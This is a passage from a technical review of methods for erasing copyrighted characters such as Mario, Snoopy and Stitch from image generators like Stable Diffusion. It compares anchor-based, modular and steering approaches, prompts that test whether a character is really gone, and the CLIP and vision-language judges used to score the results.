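Both objectives depend on the text that represents the target, which is usually just a name. Using more varied text doesn't help every method, even for the same character. Pham and colleagues trained ESD on Mario's name in 20 varied contexts, paired with the anchor in the same contexts. A vision-language model's rating of how closely the results resembled Mario, converted to a 0–100 scale, fell from 16.3 to 13.5. Whole prompts made UCE forget too much, so they mixed other embeddings into the target's instead, and the rating rose from 21.8 to 26.6.

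### Why a grumpy cat is easier than Stitch

Kumari and colleagues tested whether the choice of anchor matters by replacing Grumpy Cat with "British Shorthair cat" and then with "Felidae", the cat family. Both worked well. Grumpy Cat is an easy case, though, because she looked like other cats, so any word for cats, narrow or broad, leads to roughly the right kind of picture.

Stitch, the blue alien from Disney's *Lilo & Stitch*, has no parent class that closely matches his appearance. "Alien" may produce a tall grey figure with black eyes. He passes for a dog in the film but does not look much like one, and "koala" matches only his ears and nose. Even for Snoopy, who is a beagle, "dog" is an imperfect match because he walks upright, and replacing him with "dog" may turn a cartoon into a photograph.

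An engineer could avoid the problem by choosing a very general anchor, such as the empty prompt or "toy". Forget-Me-Not, an attention-based method, needs no anchor. According to *EMMA* (2025), it drives the attention scores for the target's words towards zero, and the model then carries on as if those words were missing. Li and colleagues' *Erase but Preserve* cites earlier findings that distant anchors can leave the erasure incomplete and spoil the surroundings. A user who asks for Stitch surfing at sunset presumably still wants a surfer of about his size on the board, but an empty prompt doesn't specify a replacement.

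A suitable anchor for Stitch would therefore have his general shape but none of his distinguishing marks. English may have no word for such a thing, but the text encoder works with lists of numbers. Most possible lists don't correspond to any word, and Li and colleagues search among those for an anchor.

### Learning an anchor for each character

Their method, published in August 2026, invents a word, "Anchor*", for each character and gives it an adjustable vector. The denoiser and the text encoder stay frozen, so only the vector changes as the program minimises

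$$\alpha L_S + \beta L_D$$

where $L_S$ is a structural loss, $L_D$ is a detail loss, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights that Li and colleagues set by experiment.

The structural loss makes the anchor resemble the target in outline. The program starts from random noise and uses the prompt "Snoopy" to jump in a single step to a latent that is still very noisy and contains only a rough layout. From this latent, it estimates the finished picture twice, once with the prompt "Snoopy" and once with "Anchor*". It then blurs away the fine detail with a low-frequency filter $f_L$ and compares the results:

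$$L_S = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_L(\hat{x}_{\text{target}}) - f_L(\hat{x}_{\text{anchor}}) \rVert^2$$

The detail loss pushes the anchor away from the target's markings. An engineer picks a clean picture of Snoopy that shows the features to be erased, and the program adds enough noise to hide the details but not the shape. The denoiser then predicts that noise with "Anchor*" as its prompt:

$$L_D = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_{\text{anchor}}) \rVert^2$$

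The minus sign makes the program search for a vector that worsens the prediction, so a good anchor is one that doesn't help the model restore Snoopy's features. Kumari and colleagues had poor results when they used a similar idea to change the model's weights. Here the program can change only one vector, which the structural loss keeps near the target's shape.

The program searches each user's prompt for names on a prepared list of characters. It replaces the embedding of each matching word with the anchor's embedding, and adds the anchor's weighted end-of-text and padding embeddings to the prompt's own. The rest of the prompt stays the same. A prompt such as "videogame, plumber" contains no character's name, so it would pass through unchanged. Adding those words to the list would prevent this, but it would also affect prompts for any other plumber.

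For the early steps, the model still works from the original prompt, including "Snoopy", while the program measures how much the blurred picture changes from one step to the next. In the example Li and colleagues give, the change grows until about 720, on a scale that runs from 1,000 (pure noise) down to 0, and then shrinks. At that point the layout has settled and the program swaps in the anchor, so the scene keeps the composition the base model would have given it.

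If erasure starts late, Mickey Mouse can keep his ears, and the structural loss makes this more likely because it also preserves outlines. The approach should work better for characters recognised mostly by their colours and costume.

### The test on 80 characters

Li and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 36 human-like characters, 23 animals and 21 others. They generated 100 images of each from prompts written by GPT-4o, and used LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-3 to check whether the target character was recognisable. LLaVA-1.5 detected it in 66.9% of the base model's images and 6.0% after erasure, a drop of about nine-tenths. With the second-best method, TraSCE, an elaborate form of negative prompting, the rate was 9.5%. BLIP-3 detected the character in 4.0% of images after erasure and 5.7% with TraSCE.

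The method also changed the pictures less than its rivals did. Its SSIM, which measures structural similarity to the base model's version and is 1 for identical images, was 0.467, against 0.347 for TraSCE. Its LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference, was 0.505 against 0.693 (lower is better). On unrelated captions, the CLIP score, which measures how well image and text match, fell from 0.326 to 0.312. This is slightly odd, because those captions should contain no listed names and the program should leave them unchanged.

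Li and colleagues then removed one component at a time:

| Version | Target found (LLaVA-1.5) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 6.0% | 0.467 |
| Without the structural loss | 55.0% | 0.598 |
| Without the detail loss | 21.0% | 0.417 |
| Without changes to end-of-text and padding embeddings | 12.7% | 0.596 |
| Replacement from the first step | 3.0% | 0.319 |

Replacing the name from the beginning instead of starting late (last row) halves the detection rate but changes the picture far more. A company that cares mainly about infringement might prefer that version, while one that wants to keep its users' compositions would choose the complete method. Removing the structural loss (first removal) has a more surprising effect, because the search for an anchor then fails and most of the characters stay recognisable. The loss therefore does more than protect the background.

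All the rivals in the main comparison act during generation. To test weight-changing methods, Li and colleagues gave four of them the learned anchors in place of general ones (the empty prompt or "toy"):

| Method | Target found, general anchor | Target found, learned anchor | SSIM, general anchor | SSIM, learned anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.6% | 7.2% | 0.248 | 0.382 |
| ESD-u | 36.0% | 13.6% | 0.315 | 0.358 |
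| Concept Ablation | 6.0% | 3.2% | 0.268 | 0.315 |
| MACE | 9.0% | 17.5% | 0.282 | 0.302 |

The learned anchors made removal more thorough with three of the four methods and kept the images closer to the originals with all four. With MACE, however, the detection rate nearly doubled. Li and colleagues don't explain this. When the anchor shares the target's outline, an incomplete edit may be more likely to leave the character recognizable, but that should have affected the other methods too.

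Concept Ablation, which is three years older, matched the new method's 6.0% even with a general anchor and beat it with a learned one. The new method's advantage is that it keeps more of the picture. The comparison is also weak evidence about hand-picked anchors, because "toy" is a weak baseline. Someone who picked "dog" for Snoopy and "fish" for Nemo, as Kumari and colleagues did, might do nearly as well for those characters but would still have no obvious anchor for Stitch.

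The method carries over to other generators. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use the same text encoder and can share anchors, as can versions 2 and 2.1. SDXL needs anchors for both of its encoders and had a detection rate of 5.6% after erasure. On Z-Image, a recent flow-matching model with a transformer denoiser, LLaVA-1.5 still detected the target in 7.9% of images, and SSIM was 0.392, lower than on any of the older models. Li and colleagues give no detection rates for these generators before erasure, which makes it hard to tell how much of each character the method removed.

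### Partial removal

Since the anchor and the target are both lists of numbers, an engineer can also mix them:

$$e' = e_{\text{anchor}} + k\,(e_{\text{target}} - e_{\text{anchor}})$$

At $k = 0$ the generator uses the anchor alone, and at $k = 1$ it uses the original character. Li and colleagues raised $k$ gradually for four characters and recorded how often the judges recognised them. The structure of the pictures hardly changed, but recognition rose suddenly for Winnie the Pooh and Stitch, within a narrow range of $k$, and more gradually for Minnie Mouse and Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*. Minnie was easy to recognise at a low $k$, while Stitch required the highest $k$ of the four.

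Li and colleagues present this as a useful control, because laws and platform policies may tolerate some resemblance. But a value of $k$ that hides Stitch could leave Minnie plainly visible, so a platform would have to set it separately for each character. The platform would also need to leave some margin for characters like Pooh, because a small increase in $k$ can take them from unrecognisable to obvious.

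### Erasing hundreds of characters

A studio's takedown request is more likely to cover a whole catalogue than a single character. Every erasure can be put into the same model, but the edits then begin to interfere with one another. Liu, Zhang and Yuan (2025) measured this in *DYME*, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and everyday categories such as beavers and whales. A CLIP-based classifier still recognised 78% of the pictures of other things when five categories had been erased with MACE, but only 15% when 20 had been erased.

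DyME trains a separate LoRA module to erase each concept and switches on only the modules for concepts that a prompt requests. A request for Mickey Mouse activates Mickey's module and leaves Simba's off. Each module learns to produce the scene without the target, rather than with a substitute character, so "Mickey Mouse at a birthday party" should give a party without him.

Several modules have to work together when a prompt names several characters, and modules for similar characters tend to change the model in overlapping ways. Liu and colleagues therefore add two penalties during training. If $\Delta O_i$ is the change that module $i$ makes to the output of a cross-attention layer, one penalty grows with the cosine similarity between two modules' changes:

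$$\frac{\langle \Delta O_i, \Delta O_j \rangle}{\lVert \Delta O_i \rVert\,\lVert \Delta O_j \rVert}$$

One of DyME's two penalties is meant to make the modules' changes perpendicular so that one doesn't disturb another, although strictly the penalty is lowest when the changes point in opposite directions. The other applies a similar condition to the modules' weights, so that it also covers prompts not seen in training. During generation, DyME averages the predictions of the active modules.

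For the test, Liu and colleagues compiled ErasureBench-H, a list of 300 characters, names only, grouped into 73 series and 27 brands. Simba and Timon, for example, belong to *The Lion King*, which belongs to Disney. When a prompt named two of the characters, the classifier found at least one of them in 8.5% of DyME's images. Without the two penalties, the figure was 56.5%, so the modules do interfere with each other unless training keeps them apart.

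Liu and colleagues also used prompts that named a whole series or brand, where any one of its characters counted as a failure:

| Target in the prompt | Found, base model | Found, DyME | Other concepts preserved, base model and DyME |
|---|---|---|---|
| One character | 72.5% | 7.5% | 71.2% |
| Small series | 90.5% | 4.5% | 72.5% |
| Medium series | 93.0% | 8.0% | 67.0% |
| Large series | 95.5% | 17.5% | 51.5% |
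| Small brand | 86.5% | 6.5% | 61.5% |
| Medium brand | 90.0% | 24.5% | 10.5% |
| Large brand | 92.0% | 51.0% | 7.5% |

DyME works well for single characters and most series, but half of its images for a large brand still contain at least one of the brand's characters. MACE left characters in only 4.5% of such images, but it also reduced the preservation score from 7.5% to 2.5%. Preservation scores are this low because an image counted only if the classifier's five best matches all belonged to the right brand, and even the base model's images rarely met that requirement.

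For single characters, MACE and DyME had the same detection rate, 7.5%, but MACE scored 34.4% on preservation and DyME scored 71.2%. DyME's preservation score always equals the base model's, because a prompt that doesn't involve a target activates no modules and so runs on the base model alone. This advantage depends on knowing which modules to activate, which was easy in the tests because every prompt was "a photo of the" plus the target's name. In practice, a system would have to check whether each prompt might produce one of 300 characters. If it missed "videogame, plumber", Mario's module would stay off and the base model would draw him.

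### Changing weights or steering generation

Other methods act during generation without a list of names. Steering methods watch the denoiser's activations, the numbers it computes for each patch of the picture, and adjust them when they point towards the target. An engineer finds the direction $f$ for Snoopy by comparing average activations for prompts with and without him. At each step, the program then changes the activation $h$ of each patch to

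$$h' = h - \beta \max(\langle f, h \rangle, 0)\, f$$

where $\beta$ is the strength. A patch that doesn't point towards Snoopy stays as it is. The trouble is that other cartoon characters partly point the same way. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RASteer*, found that at the default threshold an existing version of this rule acted on 65% of the activations that belonged to characters it should have kept, and missed 21% of the target's own. Steering away from Sonic turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog.

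RASteer takes the target character's direction, $f$, and removes part of what it shares with a list of characters to keep. It removes less when the overlap is large, so that enough of the target's direction remains. With Snoopy as the target on Stable Diffusion 1.4, CLIP still detected him in 10.8% of pictures, compared with 35.0% under the older rule and 98.3% with no steering. Because the rule responds to activations rather than words, it could in principle also remove Snoopy when the prompt doesn't name him.

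Methods like these are convenient for a company that runs its own generator. The company can start erasing a character on the day a complaint arrives, and stop if it buys a licence or the copyright expires. DyME's modules offer the same flexibility.

None of these methods protects released weights, because a user can leave out the steering code, the embedding replacement or DyME's modules. The *SPEED* paper calls methods that leave the weights unchanged "fragile in open-source settings". A company that plans to publish a model has to write the erasure into the weights, as UCE, Concept Ablation and MACE do. For UCE and Concept Ablation, it could use the anchors that Li and colleagues learned. Users can then no longer avoid the erasure by leaving out a component, but Kumari and colleagues acknowledge that a user with full access to the weights can still train the character back in. Publishing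 an edited model also does not change copies of the original that people have already downloaded.

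## Prompts that test whether the character is gone

The quickest way to check an erasure is to type "a photo of Mario" and look at the result. This test is weak because most methods edit the name itself. With UCE, for instance, typing "Mario" mostly confirms that the calculation worked. A fuller test also includes other wordings.

| Kind of prompt | Example | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "a photo of Mario" | Whether the edit works on the text it was made for |
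| Name in a busy scene | "Mario on a crowded beach with two dogs" | Whether other words bring him back |
| Nickname or other name | "Jumpman", an early name for Mario | Whether the edit extends beyond one word |
| Short description | "a stout man with a moustache, red cap and blue overalls" | Whether his marks still call up the rest of him |
| Long description | The same, plus his gloves, shoes, build and surroundings | The same, with stronger cues |
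| Generic keywords | "videogame, plumber" | Whether the model still draws him when the prompt mentions none of his marks |

Indirect prompts, such as descriptions and keywords, suggest the character without naming it. They share less text with the erased name, but that doesn't always make them a harder test, because the base model may not respond to them either. He et al. changed one random letter in the names of 50 characters, and Playground v2.5 could then draw only 8 of them. With three letters changed, it drew one. If an erased model fails to draw Mario from "Marro", that therefore proves very little, since the base model would probably have failed too. Adding unrelated words such as "dancing" to the correct name generally didn't affect whether Playground drew the character.

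### Counting characters in 50 pictures

He and colleagues' 2024 study established indirect prompting as a problem for characters. Their 50 characters come from 18 studios and subsidiaries and range from Mickey Mouse and Batman to Doraemon and Cuphead. For each character $C$, a generator $f$ makes a picture from a prompt of type $p$, with or without some protective measure $m$. A judge, $d$, gives the picture a 1 if it shows the character and a 0 if it doesn't, and the first score adds these up over the list $\mathcal{D}$:

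$$\text{DETECT}(f,p,m) = \sum_{C \in \mathcal{D}} d\big(C, f_{p,m}(C)\big)$$

The maximum DETECT score is 50, and lower is better. Each run has only one picture per character, so a DETECT of 4 doesn't mean the other 46 characters are gone. A character that appears in one picture out of twenty will usually go uncounted, though a popular service would produce it many times a day.

Because a useless generator can have a perfect DETECT, the study adds a second score for whether users get roughly what they wanted. GPT-4 reduces each character to a general description, $s(C)$, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. Another model then looks at the picture and estimates the probability, $c$, that it fits:

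$$\text{CONS}(f,p,m) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{C \in \mathcal{D}} c\big(s(C), f_{p,m}(C)\big)$$

As reference points, He and colleagues scored pictures made from the correct names (0.74) and from names with three wrong letters (0.33). CONS is a lenient measure because any cartoon mouse satisfies it and it doesn't measure the rest of the scene.

Names produced 60% of the characters, an average DETECT of 30.3. The 48% for nameless descriptions seems to reflect favourable wording. GPT-4 wrote 100 descriptions of each character, and the team ranked them by how close their embeddings were to the name's. The top-ranked descriptions produced 24 characters (48%), but the bottom-ranked ones produced only 16. A tester who tries a single description could therefore easily underestimate what the model can still draw.

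Keywords varied even more. The study also tested adding the character's name as a negative prompt:

| Prompt, without the name | Characters detected | With the name as a negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 keywords that often share captions with the name | 19.7 | 12.3 |
| 10 curated keywords | 14.0 | 7.0 |
| 20 curated keywords | 28.0 | 20.7 |
| 50 curated keywords | 29.7 | 16.0 |
| Description | 21.0 | 10.3 |

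Fifty keywords worked almost as well as the character's name. Five words chosen by counting captions in LAION did better than ten other words and nearly matched a whole description. The team also counted words in three collections of plain text, but the words from LAION worked better for most list lengths. They suggest this is because image generators often train on LAION. If so, the words that produce a character are not necessarily the ones that describe him best, and a tester who writes descriptions by hand may miss the most effective prompts.

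### Rewriting and negative prompts

He and colleagues then tried to stop Playground v2.5 from drawing the characters when a user typed their names. They tested negative prompts and prompt rewriting by GPT-4, separately and together.

| Measure | Characters detected | CONS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Negative prompt: name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 0.72 |
| Rewriting | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Rewriting, with the name as negative prompt | 7.7 | 0.81 |
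| Rewriting, with the name and ten keywords as negative prompt | 4.3 | 0.81 |

Rewriting more than halves the count, and adding the longest negative prompt brings it down to about 4. CONS even rises slightly, probably because the rewritten prompts are more detailed. Rewriting alone seems to fail when the new prompt keeps words closely tied to the character. Rewrites that still produced the character contained 0.67 of its five strongest keywords on average, compared with 0.39 for those that didn't. A negative prompt of just "copyrighted character" changed nothing, presumably because those words don't describe a particular look for the model to avoid.

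The combination also worked on other generators, reducing the count from 33.0 to 1.7 on SDXL and from 33.7 to 2.0 on DeepFloyd IF. It was less effective on VideoFusion, a video generator, where 11.3 of 28.3 characters remained.

All these results depend on the system identifying which character to put in the negative prompt, which is harder when the user doesn't type a name like "Mario". The team tested a language model as a detector on 200 descriptions of characters and 200 ordinary prompts. It caught 94% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary prompts. But the team had picked the ordinary prompts because they were unlikely to raise copyright problems, so the test gives little evidence of how the detector would handle a prompt like "videogame, plumber", which looks ordinary but produces Mario.

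Chiba-Okabe and Su repeated the benchmark with GPT-4o as the judge instead of GPT-4V and with slightly shorter descriptions. Using the same generator, Playground v2.5, and the same list of characters, they counted 39.3 characters from names, nine more than He and colleagues, and 13.3 from descriptions, about eight fewer. The changes in judge and wording probably account for much of the difference, so a removal method that leaves ten characters in one paper may be no better than one that leaves fifteen in another.

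Their own method, PREGen, rewrites a prompt in 20 ways, generates 20 pictures and returns the most typical one. On descriptions, it left between 0 and 1 characters on average, depending on the generator. Plain rewriting with negative prompts, which takes less computation, already left only 0.7 to 1.3, so it accounts for most of the improvement. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) tries the still simpler approach of adding an instruction to be creative and not to infringe copyright. In one example, the generator PixArt then produced a non-infringing picture for a prompt naming Lightning McQueen, the car from Pixar's *Cars*.

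He and colleagues tested generators from 2023 and 2024 and assumed that nobody could change the models' weights. Their study shows that indirect prompts work on unprotected models and that measures taken during generation can block many of these prompts. It doesn't show how a model with an erased character would respond to them.

### Newer generators

Companies have since put more filters around their generators. In March 2026, Hoag, Modas and colleagues at Sony tested 14 generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4 and Nano Banana, for *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026). They wrote 1,809 prompts for 201 fictional characters, celebrities and company logos. Some prompts gave the name, with or without a description. Others left out the name and gave either a description of about 30 or 60 words or a list of up to 50 keywords.

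On average, the generators refused prompts without a name 7–8% of the time and produced a recognisable character 27–28% of the time. The three kinds of nameless prompt gave almost the same results, so using 60 words was no more effective than using 30.

The generators differed far more in how they treated names. Two Amazon models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused about 80% of prompts containing a name, and most of those they accepted were for logos. Stability AI's commercial models refused about 1% of all prompts, and the three models with downloadable weights, including FLUX.1-dev, refused none. As an illustration, Hoag and colleagues show one Wonder Woman result for each of 56 combinations of generator and prompt type. Fifteen were refusals, and their detector found her in 40 of the 41 images.

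The 27–28% figure is only a rough guide to characters. It includes celebrities, who were much harder to produce than anything else, and logos, which were easier. The detector also looked for any protected figure or logo rather than the one requested, and it classified only 68% of a labelled test set correctly. Because the tests covered whole services, a picture without Wonder Woman could result from a filter, a rewriting step, or a model that can't draw her. The results do show that filtering names leaves much of the problem in place, and that newer models still have it.

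### Five levels of prompts for an erased Mario

Pham and colleagues tested indirect prompts on models that had actually undergone erasure. They removed Mario from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five methods. Each time they compared the ordinary version, which erases a single name or phrase, with a "diversified" version that erases him in many contexts. Besides UCE and ESD, they used AP, AGE and ACE, three more recent methods that also retrain the denoiser. They then generated 1,000 pictures at five levels of difficulty:

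- Level 0 gives only the name, as in "A photo of Mario".
- Level 1 adds an action, such as fighting.
- Level 2 adds an object. One of the prompts has Mario eating a cape.
- Level 3 adds another character, such as Princess Peach.
- Level 4 leaves out the name. It describes a short, stocky Italian plumber with a red hat, a thick moustache, blue overalls and white gloves, and places him "in Mushroom Kingdom cartoon with Nintendo style".

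The table breaks down the resemblance ratings by level, from 0 (no resemblance to Mario) to 100 (clearly him):

| Method | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (no name) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.6 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 17.3 | 77.3 |
| UCE, diversified | 8.4 | 0.6 | 6.1 | 33.1 | 84.6 |
| ESD | 9.8 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 17.9 | 48.5 |
| ESD, diversified | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 59.1 |
| AP | 6.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 15.1 | 38.1 |
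| AP, diversified | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5.1 | 33.8 |
| AGE | 7.4 | 10.9 | 9.6 | 11.9 | 15.4 |
| AGE, diversified | 3.9 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| ACE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| ACE, diversified | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 |

A tester who stopped at Level 2 would conclude that UCE had removed Mario almost completely, but the same model draws something very close to him when the prompt leaves out his name. UCE's overall rating of 21.8 doesn't accurately describe its performance in either case.

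Adding actions and objects to the prompt at Level 1 didn't make the test harder for four of the five methods, whose scores are no higher than those for the bare name. Resemblance rises again at Level 3, when Princess Peach or another character joins the scene. Captions that mention Peach often mention Mario too, so her name may act as an indirect prompt for him, though Pham and colleagues don't test this.

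Erasing Mario in many contexts helps most when the prompt contains his name. Over the first four levels, it lowers ESD's average from 8.2 to 2.1. At Level 4, where the prompts omit his name, it improves the results for AP and AGE but worsens them for UCE, ESD and ACE. Pham and colleagues report the Level 4 result for AP in the main paper and leave the other four methods to the appendix. The mixed result makes sense because, for the methods that retrain the denoiser, every training prompt still contains the word "Mario". The twenty prompts about Mario running, jumping and fighting therefore train the model on his name but not on descriptions such as "Italian plumber".

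With UCE, the diversified version may even help preserve the model's ability to generate Mario. It mixes in embeddings of related words, such as "plumber", and adds these words to the list of concepts to preserve. If "plumber" already leads partly to Mario in the base model, the edit preserves that association.

ACE scores 1.4 at Level 4, so even on this old model a method can resist a prompt that doesn't name the character. It also kept other copyrighted characters fairly well, with a resemblance score of 89.2 compared with UCE's 94.8. But the paper doesn't test whether the model can still draw an Italian plumber who isn't Mario, and ACE could have scored low partly by removing that ability too.

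The Level 4 result is also limited to one character, Mario, and one basic wording, which names his owner and the place where he lives. Pham and colleagues give no scores for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 at any of the five levels. The base model might score 95 at Level 4, or it might score only 80, in which case UCE would have had almost no effect there.

### Descriptions of logos and everyday things

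*EMMA*, a benchmark presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, includes scores for the base model. It covers 206 concepts in five domains: objects, celebrities, art styles, unsafe content and copyright. Its explicit prompts contain the concept's name, sometimes joined to another word, as in "cutecat". Its implicit prompts, all written by ChatGPT, use synonyms or nicknames, one-sentence descriptions, or longer ones.

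The copyright domain consists of 30 brand logos, such as those of Converse, McDonald's and Lego's rival in the toy shop, Play-Doh. Its results therefore apply to characters only by analogy. *EMMA* reports the share of pictures without the logo, and the table below turns this around to show how often a classifier still found it:

| Prompt | Base model | ESD | UCE | MACE | Concept Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
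| Name | 42.7% | 9.9% | 6.4% | 10.2% | 27.3% |
| Name with a prefix | 20.6% | 4.6% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 18.1% |
| Synonym or nickname | 15.2% | 7.1% | 5.4% | 5.8% | 14.3% |
| Short description | 20.0% | 14.7% | 13.8% | 13.1% | 19.6% |
| Long description | 15.8% | 10.8% | 11.5% | 10.5% | 17.6% |

Compared with unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD, UCE and MACE remove at least three-quarters of the logos when the prompt gives the name, but only about a quarter to a third when it gives a description. The logo appears in no more than 15% of these methods' pictures with either kind of prompt, but for descriptions this is partly because the unedited model rarely draws a logo from a description. Concept Ablation has almost no effect on short descriptions, and with long ones the logo appears slightly more often than it does with the unedited model.

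The descriptions were clear enough for people to recognize the logos. *EMMA* reports that four English speakers, shown a sample of the descriptions with five possible answers for each, identified the logo every time. The generator's low scores must have another cause, and a likely one is Stable Diffusion 1.4's well-known difficulty with lettering.

Everyday objects show more clearly how much can survive erasure, because the base model draws them well. It produced the right object in 94.3% of pictures when the prompt named the object and in 76.8% when the prompt described it at length. After erasure with MACE, these figures fell to 1.4% and 29.5%. An engineer who tested only names would therefore report an almost perfect removal.

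With celebrities, the base model produced the right person in 89.7% of pictures from names but only 4.0% from short descriptions. Faces are hard to describe, and ChatGPT's instructions also allowed it to describe careers and cultural impact instead of appearance. In He and colleagues' tests, descriptions produced between half and four-fifths as many characters as names did. The comparison is rough because the models and judges differ, but characters seem closer to objects than to real people in this respect, since a cap, a cape or a pair of round ears is much easier to describe than a face.

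### Is a detailed description a request for the character?

A user who specifies the red hat, moustache, overalls, white gloves and Mushroom Kingdom has more or less asked for a picture of Mario, so it seems odd to count that picture as a failure of erasure. A test that penalises the model for combining these features as instructed would give a higher score to a method that leaves the model unable to draw moustaches or overalls, or that makes it ignore half of the prompt.

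*InGuard* (2026), a guardrail for image generators, is meant to flag requests for Doraemon, a blue robot cat from a Japanese comic, but allow "a round blue robot animal without ears" as a harmless lookalike. This seems right for a filter that checks only the prompt's wording, since the user may well want a different robot. But it leaves open what the generator should draw from that prompt.

The objection is strong against Pham and colleagues' Level 4 prompt, but it does not apply to "videogame, plumber". That prompt mentions neither a moustache nor a cap, so whatever makes the resulting picture Mario must come from the model.

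Chiba-Okabe and Su's test of the phrase "Italian plumber" supports the same reply. They compared a picture of Mario with SDXL's pictures for that phrase and for longer prompts, up to a full list of his clothes. The pictures for "an Italian plumber" were closer to Mario than those for the more detailed prompts. If the resemblance came from the user's words, the longest prompt should have come closest. Adding a red hat and blue overalls seems to have made the model give more weight to the clothes and less to the man it associates with the phrase.

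Most descriptions fall between these extremes, and a tester could handle them by counting only the identifying features that the prompt didn't mention. If the prompt asks for a moustache and overalls, only something extra, such as a red cap with an M on it, would be evidence that the generator can still produce Mario. A prompt with a wrong detail would be an even better test. GPT-4's description of Mario in Chiba-Okabe and Su's benchmark gives him a blue cap, so a generator that drew a red one anyway would be using what it had learned about Mario. None of these studies scores its pictures this way.

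Mario's owner may not care whether the details came from the prompt or the model, since the picture shows Mario either way. A company worried about complaints therefore has reason to include full descriptions in its tests. Short, vague prompts are more informative for an engineer who wants to know what the model still contributes.

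## How a judge decides whether the character is in the picture

A test with a thousand prompts produces a thousand pictures, and a person or program has to decide which of them show Mario. Researchers have used CLIP, vision-language models and human raters for this. These judges make different mistakes, some large enough to change which erasure method looks best.

### CLIP scores

The cheapest judge is the CLIP score, which measures how closely a picture $x$ matches a text $p$:

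$$\text{CLIP score}(x,p) = 100 \cdot \max\big(\cos(E_I(x), E_T(p)),\ 0\big)$$

Here $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. Some papers leave out the factor of 100, so a score of 0.32 in one paper means the same as 32 in another.

A researcher can test whether Mario has been erased by scoring how closely the model's images match the text "Mario" before and after erasure. The score should fall if the model now draws a different plumber, but it will probably fall further if the model draws a smear of colour, because a plumber still has something in common with the text. Ranking methods by the lowest score may therefore favour one that ruins the picture.

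The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture fits its prompt, can also stay almost the same while the character disappears. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025), a study from Rutgers University, used a refined form of negative prompt to keep five characters out of SDXL's pictures. It scored the pictures with CLIP and had five people judge whether they resembled the character.

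| Character | CLIP score before | CLIP score after | Character present before | Character present after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Man | 34.17 | 32.73 | 76.6% | 5.0% |
| Iron Man | 27.93 | 27.86 | 48.6% | 0% |
| Super Mario | 35.49 | 33.41 | 50.0% | 0% |
| Batman | 28.53 | 30.73 | 50.8% | 0% |
| Superman | 32.22 | 32.01 | 93.8% | 4.0% |

Batman's CLIP score rose after he disappeared from the images. This isn't a fault in CLIP, since an image can fit a prompt about a masked vigilante well without showing Batman. But no one could have told from the scores alone that the characters were gone.

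A variant of the score measures the CLIP similarity between the erased model's picture and the base model's. Pham and colleagues report this similarity and treat a lower number as better erasure. For Mario, it was 62.5 with the method AGE and 64.5 with ACE, which suggests that AGE erased him slightly better. But AGE's pictures received an average resemblance rating of 11.0 from their vision-language judge, while ACE's received only 0.3. Any change to the picture, including the background, lowers the similarity, so AGE may have altered more of each scene.

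### Choosing from a list of names

When CLIP has to choose from a list of names, the researcher puts each name into a short text $p_k$ and converts the similarities into probabilities:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(E_I(x), E_T(p_k))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(E_I(x), E_T(p_j))/\tau\big)}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the best match dominates. Researchers usually report CLIP accuracy, the share of pictures for which the target's name is the best match.

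The result depends on which other names are on the judge's list. Suppose an erased model draws a stout man in overalls who isn't Mario. If the list contains Mario, Pikachu, Elsa and Batman, the judge will probably choose Mario, and the picture will count as a failed erasure. If the list also contains "a plumber", the judge may choose that instead. The judge must also choose a name for a smear of colour, and on a list of 50 it will rarely choose Mario, so a ruined picture usually passes the test.

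Pham and colleagues' experiments with everyday objects show how much the counting rule can matter. They checked pictures with ResNet-50, an older classifier with a fixed list of categories. One rule counted an erasure as successful if the target wasn't the classifier's top prediction, and the other if it wasn't in the top five. When they asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for cassette players before any erasure, the right category was missing from first place in 88.0% of the pictures, probably because the classifier often ranked a closely related category higher. It was missing from the top five in only 6.8%. Under the top-prediction rule, a method that did nothing would therefore have an 88% success rate.

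The same problem could arise with Mario and Luigi. A classifier that often confuses them would give a low detection rate for Mario both before and after the erasure.

### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language judge's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. He et al. asked GPT-4V whether it detected any copyrighted character and, if so, which one. They compared its answers with the majority vote of six of the paper's authors on 200 generated pictures of 20 characters. They also tested other judges, 50 more characters, and a question that named the character.

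| Judge | Accuracy, open question | Accuracy, character named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82.5% | 69.0% |
| LLaVA-34b | 78.0% | 66.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 71.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4V, 50 other characters | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet, 50 other characters | 78.0% | 49.1% |

Naming the character in the question made every judge less accurate. Perhaps a question such as "Is this Elsa?" makes the model more likely to answer yes, though He and colleagues don't say whether the extra errors were false alarms or misses. But the open question works only for characters that the judge can name unaided, which include Mario but may not include the hero of an obscure comic.

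An accuracy of 82.5% also sounds better than it is, because two judges who answer at random will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

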